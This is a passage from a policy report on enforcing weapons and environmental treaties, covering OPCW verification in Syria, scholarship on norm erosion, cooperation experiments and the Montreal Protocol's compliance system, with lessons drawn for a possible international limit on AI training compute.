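In 2013, the threat of bombing had brought Syria into the treaty in under four weeks, while in 2020 a three-month deadline and the possible loss of its vote at the OPCW achieved nothing. The penalty was too small to matter to a government fighting for survival. Complying would also have been dangerous, because a full declaration would have shown where the sarin came from and given prosecutors evidence of war crimes. The OPCW could not offer Syria a strong enough reason to take that risk.

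### What inspectors have found since December 2024

The government fell on 8 December 2024. Two months later the head of the OPCW met Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. The delegation included a member of the attribution team, which had never had anyone in Syria. Inspection teams began work in March 2025.

The Assad government declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. A location could be on that list because it once housed an office or because of something that happened there years ago, so the figure is not a count of secret stockpiles. By late May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. At that pace, visiting a hundred would take about six years. According to a report from Syria's state news agency,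 *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), the OPCW and several Syrian ministers have since agreed to work faster.

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a warfare agent and a product of its breakdown. Further samples from the barrels in January 2026 contained another agent as well. Interviews with former weapons experts also supported the OPCW's long-held belief that the old government had not declared its whole programme.

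The largest find came in May 2026, when a team discovered dozens of munitions, including bombs and rockets, at several undeclared locations on the northern coast and in the centre of the country. It also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syrian officials had already handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March.

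In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the newly found material. Until then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared production facility without knowing how many existed.

Destruction began in August, when inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs. Syria announced this to the Security Council on 3 September. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. The bombs were empty, so this removed the means of delivering a poison but not the poison itself. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on 23 November a Syrian minister announced that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. Earlier that month, inspectors had identified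 what they believe to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

Evidence can disappear even under a cooperative government. Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders and some storage containers at a site near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, they found only the containers. Someone had removed the cylinders and reportedly destroyed them at a scrap yard, the Security Council heard (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The Syrian army opened an investigation, but inspectors may never learn what the cylinders held.

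### A government that cannot do the work alone

Syria's new government took over the duty to declare and destroy the country's chemical weapons without knowing what its predecessor had hidden.

A 2025 decision by the OPCW's Executive Council, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, lists the obstacles. Records have gaps, few people understand the old programme, and Syria is short of money and equipment. Armed groups threaten the sites, and air strikes have hit some of them. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had forced some visits to be cancelled. Inspectors also had to leave Syria for several weeks in spring 2026 because of threats in the region.

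Getting to a site can be dangerous too. Within six months of the government's fall, unexploded weapons killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria, according to a count by the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity that clears explosives (cited in OPCW, 2025).

In November 2025 the head of the OPCW sent the Executive Council a "needs and gaps assessment", which compares what Syria must provide with what it has. The OPCW drew it up after consulting the Syrian authorities, but by May 2026 they had still not sent written comments. The assessment covers four areas:

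- equipment to reach sites safely, protect teams, and store, move and destroy chemicals
- experts who can make sure that the work is safe, legal and credible
- training to prevent accidents and avoid losing track of evidence
- the minimum conditions for sending a team to a suspected site

The head of the OPCW expects the remaining work to be more complex than removing the declared arsenal, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). This is plausible because in 2013 the government gave inspectors a list of what to collect and where it was, while now the government and the inspectors have to draw up the list together.

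The Executive Council now lets Syria destroy newly found weapons on the spot if it cannot safely store or move them. Syria must first declare the weapons and agree on a plan with the OPCW, but it need not wait for the Council's approval. Inspectors must still verify the destruction and preserve evidence of past attacks. Russia objected that this set a dangerous precedent. The concern has some basis, since a future violator might want to destroy evidence quickly, but the Council expressly limited the decision to Syria's circumstances.

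### Restoring Syria's rights

The 2021 suspension was to last until Syria met all the demands made in 2020. In November 2025 the Conference made that condition much looser. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", and stated that this set no precedent.

The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with both the United States and Russia agreeing. As late as 24 May, the OPCW reported that Syria had not completed any of the measures. The June declaration was real progress, but 19 outstanding issues remained open in September.

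The OPCW restored Syria's rights without insisting on the literal terms of its main condition. It had suspended them because the previous government lied and obstructed, while the new one was opening sites and handing over documents. Insisting on the original terms would have punished the new government for not knowing where its predecessor had hidden things. However, the OPCW has lifted its only formal penalty before the inventory is complete, and if cooperation falters it will have to suspend the rights again.

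### Would Syria have been better off without the treaty?

Syria's compliance was dreadful, but the treaty could still have been effective.

If Syria had stayed out of the treaty and the United States had gone ahead with its air strikes in 2013, it would probably have aimed at air bases, launchers and command posts and left most of the chemicals alone, since bombing a store of nerve agent can poison people who live nearby. The United States did strike Syrian sites in 2017 and 2018, but inspectors were still finding hidden munitions in 2026.

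Without strikes or a treaty, the government would have kept all 1,300 tonnes and learned that it could kill a thousand people with sarin without punishment.

Either way, a large arsenal would have stayed in a country where territory kept changing hands. Islamic State was seizing Syrian military bases by the summer of 2014 and was willing to use chemical weapons. When the government collapsed ten years later, any remaining stockpile would have been left to whoever reached it first. The 75 cylinders that ended up in a scrap yard suggest how easily such items get lost. Removing the declared chemicals prevented this, and I can see no other plausible event in 2013 that would have.

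The treaty may also have reduced the number of people killed in government attacks. No later chemical attack killed nearly as many people as the one in Ghouta. A smaller supply of sarin would help explain that, but so would fear of American bombing, and we can't tell from the evidence how much each contributed.

But the agreement also created false confidence, as Kerry's remark shows. Critics can also argue that it protected Assad from strikes that might have weakened him, and made other governments depend on his cooperation to remove the weapons. Nobody knows whether strikes would have shortened the war or made it worse.

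On balance the agreement was worth having, although the treaty was only partly responsible for the results. Syria would not have joined without the threat of force, but the threat alone could not have provided inspectors, rules for declaring and destroying weapons, or an organisation that both Russia and the United States would accept.

This favourable verdict may not apply to AI. Removing most of a government's sarin removes much of the danger, even if some stays hidden, because the government can poison fewer people with what is left. But a government that surrendered every forbidden AI model except one could copy the one it kept.

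### Failing to find and failing to act

The treaty achieved less than it could have, both because inspectors could not find the hidden weapons and because governments did not respond effectively to violations they knew about.

The attacks themselves were well documented. Victims reached hospitals, witnesses filmed cylinders and craters, and the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission confirmed many cases. Naming the attacker took longer, partly because the OPCW had no authority to do so until 2018. But joint investigators had blamed the government for chlorine attacks as early as 2016. Even then, a veto kept the Security Council from imposing a penalty, and better instruments or more inspectors would not have changed that.

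The hidden bombs and rockets were a failure of detection. Inspectors suspected that such weapons existed, but no one found these until 2026. Better intelligence might have helped, because a government that knew the location could have requested a challenge inspection or bombed the site.

Even so, the failure to detect violations was partly a result of the failure to act on Syria's obstruction. The inspectors' main problem was that the government would not answer their questions truthfully or show them what it had. This was clear by 2014 or soon after, when the first gaps in the declaration appeared, yet the OPCW set no deadline with a penalty until 2020. If Syria had faced a serious penalty for obstruction in 2015, inspectors might have seen more, though Assad might have held out anyway.

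Verification still had some value because it stopped the government from closing the case. According to United Nations records, the OPCW had refused to confirm Syria's declaration since 2014. The samples and unanswered questions from those years gave inspectors a place to start when the new authorities let them in.

### What is still unknown

The OPCW has begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions. Until it is finished, nobody can say what share of the arsenal Syria declared. It could be 95 per cent by weight, or much less. Weight is also a poor measure, because a few hundred kilograms of sarin matter more than tonnes of some ingredients.

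It is also unclear whether the hidden weapons were left over from before 2013 or made afterwards, which matters for judging the inspectors. If they were old bombs that the army never declared, the original declaration was false and inspectors failed to find what it left out. But if they came from a production line built after 2014, Syria had restarted its programme while inspectors were visiting the country. The documents may settle this if they are accurate and enough of them survive.

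Other questions may never be answered, because bombing, looting and ten years of war have destroyed evidence, and former officials may have moved material before they fled. The OPCW is still preparing a report on 16 further incidents of alleged use, and Syria says it is getting ready for the first court hearing over chemical attacks.

A lack of money may now delay the work. In September 2026 the United States told the Security Council that a special fund for Syria covered the expected costs for 2026 and 2027. But according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million regular annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the organization may have to suspend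 the destruction of weapons in Syria.

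## Do violations weaken a rule for everyone else?

Assad's government used chemical weapons for years and faced few consequences. Some other governments may have concluded that the ban no longer mattered much. This effect, called norm erosion, occurs when one party breaks a rule and others then feel less bound by it. An AI agreement that could survive one state's cheating might not survive ten others following its example, so any assessment of whether it works has to include the violations that the first one leads to.

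### How a violation could spread

When governments see a violator gain something and escape punishment, they may come to expect more gain and less risk from breaking the rule themselves, even if they think no worse of the rule. If this were happening, we would expect states in a similar position to the violator to start breaking the rule, and to do so more often after unpunished violations than after punished ones. Leaked papers or testimony from defectors might also show that officials cited the earlier case.

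A violation can also make governments doubt that the rule is right. The evidence would mostly be in what they say. Violators would defend their conduct openly, other governments would stop condemning it, and armed forces would drop the rule from their manuals.

Finally, a government may still think the rule is right but stop complying because it no longer expects others to comply. It would probably cite the other party's conduct, and it might comply again if the other party did. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia and did not argue that mines had become acceptable weapons. Russia had never joined the treaty, so it had not violated it.

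The ban on poison gas once depended heavily on this kind of reciprocity. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol allowed a party to retaliate if another party broke the agreement. Iraq attacked Iran with gas for years during their war, and Iran later acknowledged that it had developed chemical weapons towards the end of the war. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids use even in retaliation, and its members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. Most governments therefore have no chemical weapons to retaliate with, so one violation is much less likely to lead to others than it was in 1925.

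### What scholars disagree about

Political scientists have debated since about 2010 whether violations can destroy a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct. In *Why Some Norms Disappear*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) argue that a norm begins to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them, and disappears when others no longer regard the new practice as a violation.

One case is the 1936 rule against unrestricted submarine warfare, which required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they declined to base his sentence on that violation, partly because the American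 navy had fought in the same way.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined this case along with the norms against mercenaries and torture and the duty to declare war. They conclude that none of these norms died, though states modified or replaced them or they became obsolete. They also conclude that norms in general can survive a great deal of non-compliance because they belong to larger structures of rules.

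This helps explain the past, but it is less reassuring to a government that relies on a rule. If states modify a ban until it permits what it used to forbid, the ban no longer protects anyone from that conduct, even if some version of it survives.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (a 2013 working paper, developed into a journal article in 2020) that whether violations weaken a norm depends on what the parties dispute. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case. These disputes often make the norm more precise, and they are routine because no drafter can foresee every situation. In a dispute over validity, someone denies that the norm should bind anyone. If that denial spreads, violations become common and others stop objecting to them.

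A dispute over how a rule applies can end well, as one did over tear gas. The United States used large amounts of it in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The Chemical Weapons Convention later settled the question by allowing riot-control agents such as tear gas for policing but banning them as a method of warfare.

The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann describe how arguments about applying it turned into arguments about whether it should exist. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling.

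A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (2023), compares six cases, including whaling, torture, privateering and the slave trade. It similarly concludes that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims and to remain robust when the dispute is about how to apply them. The cause could partly run the other way, because a government that has already lost interest in a rule has more reason to attack its validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also accept that constant violation will eventually weaken a norm, whatever the violators say about it.

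Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, uses a broader set of indicators in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019). He considers the nature of the violations in Syria, how third parties reacted, whether states' beliefs and practice agree with the norm, and how far institutions carry it out. He concludes that the violations were serious but that the overall trend did not amount to erosion of the norm.

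Soon after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) had made the bolder claim, in *Taboo or not taboo*, that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because of the outcry and because Syria joined the Convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists facts that cast doubt on this claim. The threatened air strikes did not happen, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign responsibility for Ghouta, and few of those involved seemed likely to face trial.

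Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Price emphasizes condemnation and institutions, while Panke and Petersohn look first at conduct and punishment. Governments can condemn an attack unanimously and still learn from it that such attacks succeed. According to Smetana and Onderco's *Bringing the Outsiders in* (2019), scholars know a good deal about how norms change but much less about the role of violations.

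### What a denial reveals

Every party accused of using chemical weapons in Syria denied it. Even Islamic State denied it, as Price observed in Good Authority (2017). The group published films of executions it carried out, so its denial suggests it thought being seen to use gas would damage it in a way that beheadings would not.

A government that denies breaking a rule implies that breaking it would be wrong, so it isn't asking anyone to accept a new standard. Other governments can go on treating the act as a violation. Secrecy also limits the violator, which may have to use smaller weapons, avoid witnesses, or give up openly threatening to do it again. Openly defending chemical warfare would do more harm to the norm against it than denying it, even if there were fewer attacks.

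But a leader may falsely deny an attack only because he fears sanctions or a trial, so his denial is weak evidence of what he believes and better evidence of what he expects others to believe. Denial also doesn't stop others from learning that cheating works. If a government gasses a town, denies it and wins the battle, an observer may conclude that the best course is to attack and then deny it.

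Accusations can also be insincere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony prepared for the US Congress, the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of biological warfare for decades, starting in 1949. A government that makes a false accusation is still appealing to the ban, but a long series of false accusations can make true ones harder to believe.

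### Chemical weapons outside Syria's government

Several other parties have used, or probably used, chemical weapons since 2013. UN and OPCW investigators found in 2016 that Islamic State had used mustard gas. Islamic State was an armed group that rejected the system of states and treaties, so its conduct is weak evidence of how well the ban restrains governments.

In February 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. North Korea, the main suspect, has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Three more people later fell ill, probably by accident, and one of them died, according to Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*. Another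 Novichok agent poisoned Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia for both Novichok attacks, and Russia denied involvement.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) treats the killing in Kuala Lumpur and the Salisbury poisoning as signs of erosion. These attacks show that the ban did not stop the perpetrators. It is less clear that they weakened the ban's hold on other governments, because those governments responded by extending the rules. In 2019 the Convention's members unanimously added Novichok agents to its most dangerous category of chemicals. *The CWC at 25* describes this as the first amendment to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and Russia had submitted proposals of its own. The same history describes the power to name attackers, which members created in 2018, as a new norm that grew out of the violations in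 Syria.

The war in Ukraine is a harder test. Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions with riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). That would be about eight times a day. About 3,000 of the incidents left soldiers needing medical attention.

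The OPCW has confirmed gas in only a few of these incidents. According to OPCW (2024), two laboratories working separately found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. OPCW (2025) then confirmed CS in samples linked to three incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region in October 2024. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent* (2025) reported that the samples came from four grenade shells, three patches of soil and two of vegetation, and that the organisation did not blame either side. Ukraine asked for help again over an incident near the village of Mariivka in February 2025, which OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) covers.

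In November 2026 Ukraine sent the Convention's members the first investigation to link the tear gas to the Russian military. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says the case concerns a grenade dropped on a trench in September 2024, and that investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW helped with the investigation and its designated laboratories confirmed the gas, but Ukraine itself attributed the attack to Russian troops. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication.

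Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of gas and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The OPCW's existing attribution team cannot simply take the case, because its members set the team up only for Syria.

Russia also invokes the ban against Ukraine. In July 2026 it told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April, according to the Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). The United States had accused Russia of using the same chemical in 2024. Russia and Ukraine each deny using gas illegally and demand that the other stop. Neither disputes the ban's validity by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test.

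Frequent use could still erode the ban. Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use tear gas to force soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. If this tactic stays normal for years, other armies may come to treat tear gas as ordinary equipment, even while their diplomats condemn it. I expect any erosion to start with riot-control agents, since armies and police already own them and they seldom kill by themselves. It might stop there and leave the ban on sarin strong.

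### Did Syria cause any of this?

Many analysts think chemical weapons helped Assad. CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, published in 2024 by an American think tank, argues that Vladimir Putin learned from Syria that he could test other governments' willingness to uphold the ban. When the paper came out, Assad had recovered most of his territory and rejoined the Arab League. SWP's *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019), from a German research institute, cites a count of 336 chemical attacks in Syria, 98 per cent of them by government forces, and calls the weapons a "game-changer". If that is right, other governments could have learned that chemical weapons bring military benefits and little punishment.

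The individual cases are only weak evidence that Syria's chemical attacks encouraged others. Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, before the Syrian war. North Korea had its own chemical arsenal and its own reasons for wanting Kim Jong Nam dead. Russian agents had killed Alexander Litvinenko in London with radioactive polonium in 2006, so Moscow did not need Assad's example to consider an exotic poison. Armies had also used tear gas against entrenched soldiers long before the Syrian war.

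Syria's example may still have influenced Russia. Russian diplomats spent years defending Assad, and they saw how little the OPCW could do without the Security Council. This could have made Russian commanders less worried about the consequences of using gas in Ukraine. But nobody has published an order or meeting record showing that it did, and events would look much the same if Russia had acted for other reasons.

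The governments that did not copy Syria are also evidence of whether violations spread. Price noted in 2017 that there was no stampede of would-be violators. This is weak evidence for nerve agents, because few governments had any left. It is stronger for chlorine, which nearly every government can obtain, yet there has been no confirmed case since 2013 of another government dropping it on its own towns. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes continuing allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. Proof that the army had used chlorine in the civil war there would be stronger evidence of copying than the attacks in Salisbury or Kuala Lumpur.

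Iraq killed thousands of people with gas in the 1980s, a much larger violation than Syria's, and the Reagan administration largely played it down (American Legion, 2013). Iran began a chemical programme in response, but most states did not, and by 1993 governments had agreed on a far stricter ban. Syria's attacks probably made a few governments less afraid of punishment, but there is little sign that they changed what governments think of chemical weapons.

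### A violation that nobody could copy

According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated the treaty from March 1975, when it took effect. Biopreparat, the programme's ostensibly civilian branch, employed at least 30,000 people. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

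Foreign governments had some reason for suspicion after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But nobody outside the Soviet Union understood the programme's scale until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected.

A norm can stay strong even when the agreement behind it is ineffective. While the Soviet violation stayed secret, it could hardly weaken the norm, because other governments could not learn from it that cheating was worthwhile. The ban therefore kept its reputation for most of two decades. But it did not protect those governments from Soviet biological weapons, and it may have made them less safe by encouraging them to believe that the danger had passed.

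The Soviet programme also shows that a mistaken belief that another country is cheating can make violations worse. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a long history of the programme, argue that Soviet officials apparently increased production of weaponised anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were making it too (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but the treaty had no inspections that might have convinced Moscow of this.

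Governments responded to the discovery of secret biological weapons programmes much as they later did to Syria. Wunderlich and colleagues describe how the discoveries in the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa revived the debate on verification. Treaty members spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the approach in 2001. The revelations did not set off a rush to build biological weapons. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so its programme gave other states little reason to cheat.

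An open violation is more likely to encourage others to cheat than a secret one, but it also lets other parties protect themselves and repair the agreement. If the violation stays secret, the norm survives but the danger remains. In an AI agreement, better verification could therefore weaken the norm by exposing more cheating. It would usually still be worthwhile, because the same inspections can clear honest states of false suspicion.

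### What experiments show about copying

Researchers can observe copying directly in a laboratory. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. They could keep their tokens or put any number of them into a common project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. If everyone contributed all 20, each student would end up with 32. But a student got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed, so they always earned more by keeping it.

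The researchers asked the students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The answers could determine what the students earned, so careless answers could cost them money. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average.

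Contributions in such a mixed group tend to fall over time. Suppose three players match the average contribution of the rest of their group, while a fourth gives nothing. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, each sees an average of 8 among the others and gives 8 in the next round. They then give 5.3, and by the sixth round less than 2. In a group of twenty with a single free rider, the other nineteen would still be giving about 9 tokens in the sixth round. One free rider therefore lowers contributions much faster in a small group, and only a handful of states are near the front of AI development.

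Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, observed a similar decline among 140 people over ten rounds. They attribute it mainly to people who only partly match what others contribute.

Field studies suggest that breaking one rule can weaken respect for other rules. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley in the Dutch city of Groningen. When the walls were clean, 33 per cent of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground. When graffiti covered the walls despite a sign forbidding it, 69 per cent did. In another of the six experiments, an envelope visibly containing five euros stuck out of a letterbox. Thirteen per cent of passers-by stole it when the area was clean, 27 per cent when the letterbox had graffiti on it, and 25 per cent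 when there was litter around it.

These effects are large for a small amount of graffiti, and later work gives reasons for caution. Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, criticised the statistics and warned that observers may have seen what they expected to see. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, ran three field experiments in Germany and again found that violations encouraged others, including violations of different norms. But when they varied how much people could gain, the effect appeared only when little was at stake.

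This limit matters for treaties. A cyclist with a flyer hardly thinks about what to do with it and takes a cue from the wall. A government deciding whether to build a forbidden weapon has advisers, rivals and a great deal to lose, so another state's violation is less likely to sway it by suggestion alone. The violation can still change what the government expects to gain or lose by building the weapon.

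Governments also have choices that the students lacked. In the basic laboratory game, a player can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which hurts everyone in the group. A government can keep complying and impose sanctions on the violator alone.

Survey experiments indicate that many citizens would rather sanction or shame a violator than have their own country stop complying. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in 26 countries how their governments should respond to countries that did not cut their use of fossil fuels. Few wanted their own country to stop making cuts in return. Support was much higher for economic sanctions and public shaming, especially if the polluter was violating a treaty. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) ran experiments in the United States and China and gave their conclusion in the title, *Commitment failures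 are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*.

Climate policy is an easy test for a rule, because a country that cuts its emissions does not expose itself to attack by a country that fails to. States at war behave more like the conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that in twentieth-century wars, each side's compliance tended to match its enemy's, most strongly when both had ratified the relevant treaty. An AI restriction between military rivals would probably resemble the laws of war more than climate policy.

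### Would early violations hurt a young AI rule more?

States have condemned poison gas for more than a century, but an AI agreement would have no such tradition behind it. Officials would have few habits of compliance, and nobody would know how others would react to a violation until the first cases set expectations.

Young rules do not always break, however. The major navies abandoned the submarine rule when it was only a few years old. The Geneva Protocol was ten years old when Italy, a party to it, used mustard gas in Ethiopia. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, carried out at least 375 chemical attacks in China from 1937 to 1945. Yet the main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They all had stockpiles and feared retaliation. Gas also seldom offered a decisive advantage, whereas unrestricted submarine warfare could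 starve an enemy of supplies.

On that comparison, the temptation to break a rule matters more than the rule's age, which is a problem for a restriction on powerful AI. Many governments would want the most capable AI system in the world, while few want to be like Assad. If a state trained a forbidden model and visibly gained from it in war, science or trade, its example would encourage others to cheat much more than Syria's could have.

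Governments would also find it easier to doubt that an AI rule was right, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't provoke the revulsion that poison gas does. A compute limit has to change as algorithms improve, so arguments over how to apply it could turn into arguments over whether any limit makes sense. Regular revision might prevent this by giving critics a forum to argue their case. Panke and Petersohn's *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) found, in six illustrative cases, that challengers turned to non-compliance when a norm was not part of an international negotiating system.

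The greatest danger is probably that states will abandon their limits once a rival does. A state that paused AI development would still have its chips and engineers and could resume within weeks, whereas a state that destroyed its nerve agents cannot quickly answer a gas attack in kind. With only two or three leading powers, one confirmed breakout could lead all the others to stop complying. A false alarm might do the same. A rival that discovered a more efficient algorithm could produce a surprisingly capable model within the compute limit, and from outside it might look as if it had cheated.

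Smaller violations need not be so harmful, and some may even help. A late report or a disputed training run would give the parties a chance to clarify the rule while little was at stake. The use of tear gas in the Vietnam War eventually led to this kind of clarification. But a small violation would do more damage if the violator openly dismissed the rule and nobody objected.

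## Can help, openness and negotiation bring violators back?

When one party breaks an agreement, the others usually start by asking why. If the cause is an unclear rule, a lack of money or a delay in building a factory, they can clarify the rule, lend money or allow more time without threatening anyone. Supporters of the managerial approach believe that most violations can end this way. Some large ones have, including the American and Russian failure to destroy their chemical weapons on time. The same methods achieved almost nothing with the Assad government in Syria.

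### What the tools are

Most of the other tools depend on reporting. Each government regularly describes what it has done to carry out the agreement, and other members look for gaps. Writing the report also makes officials find out what their own country's companies are doing. A missing report is an early sign of trouble, though often the only problem is that a ministry is understaffed.

If a report looks wrong, other members can ask for clarification. They may want a state to explain its conduct, or they may need to agree on what a vague clause requires of everyone. Trapp notes that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can also ask the Executive Council to help clear up doubts about its own compliance. This is useful to a government facing a false accusation.

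Technical and financial help is for states that would comply if they could. The OPCW's staff have visited member states to help them, sometimes with experts from other members. Such help works only if the violation stems from a lack of capacity, so someone has to diagnose the cause first.

Agreed timetables break an overdue obligation into smaller steps with dates. A government that promises only to finish in ten years can hide a lack of progress for nine of them, but if it must also build a plant by next June, it can't hide a delay in building it beyond that date.

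In peer review, experts from other member countries examine a government's record and question its officials. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, meet about every three years to discuss one another's reports on their power plants. Officials may speak more freely to fellow regulators than to an accuser. But reviewers whose own countries will soon be reviewed have a reason to be gentle.

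The last tool is a standing body that hears cases before anyone considers a sanction. It spares governments from having to accuse a rival on their own, and it can treat similar violations alike.

Governments use much the same methods on companies at home. In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon cite several studies of environmental regulators which found that most agencies fine fewer than 5 per cent of the firms they notify of a violation. But the other firms still know they could be fined. Zaelke and Higdon recommend combining help with deterrence.

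### How the ozone treaty treats violators

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals has one of the best-developed systems of this kind. A ten-member Implementation Committee hears cases brought by another party to the treaty, the treaty's secretariat or the violator itself. The committee looks for a friendly solution and recommends it to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. The agreed responses begin with help, such as money, technology and advice on collecting data. A formal caution comes next, and the most severe response is suspending some of the state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funds.

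A government that expects to miss a deadline can get a plan and perhaps some money by reporting itself. Russia did so in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the start of 1996. The committee was friendly, but Russia still had something to lose, because the parties supported financial help with conditions attached, including regular reports and limits on Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the limits. Other governments then helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000, about five years late.

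### CFC-11

A harder case began around 2012, when someone started making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers had once widely used this chemical to make insulating foam. The treaty required all members to end production by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues discovered the violation from air samples taken at remote sites around the world, not from anyone's report. They described it in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature* in 2018. CFC-11 survives for about fifty years in the atmosphere, so without new production its concentration should fall at a fairly predictable rate. After 2012 the fall slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a new source in the north, because air takes roughly a year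 to mix across the equator.

From these changes, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, give or take 5,000 tonnes. Plausible changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could explain some of this increase, and as much as half in their more detailed models, but not all of it. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11 produced in the past, but such leaks did not fit the pattern.

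Identifying the country took another year and required stations closer to the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind came from a polluting region, the instruments recorded spikes above the normal background. The researchers modelled where the air had been to estimate how much gas each region had released.

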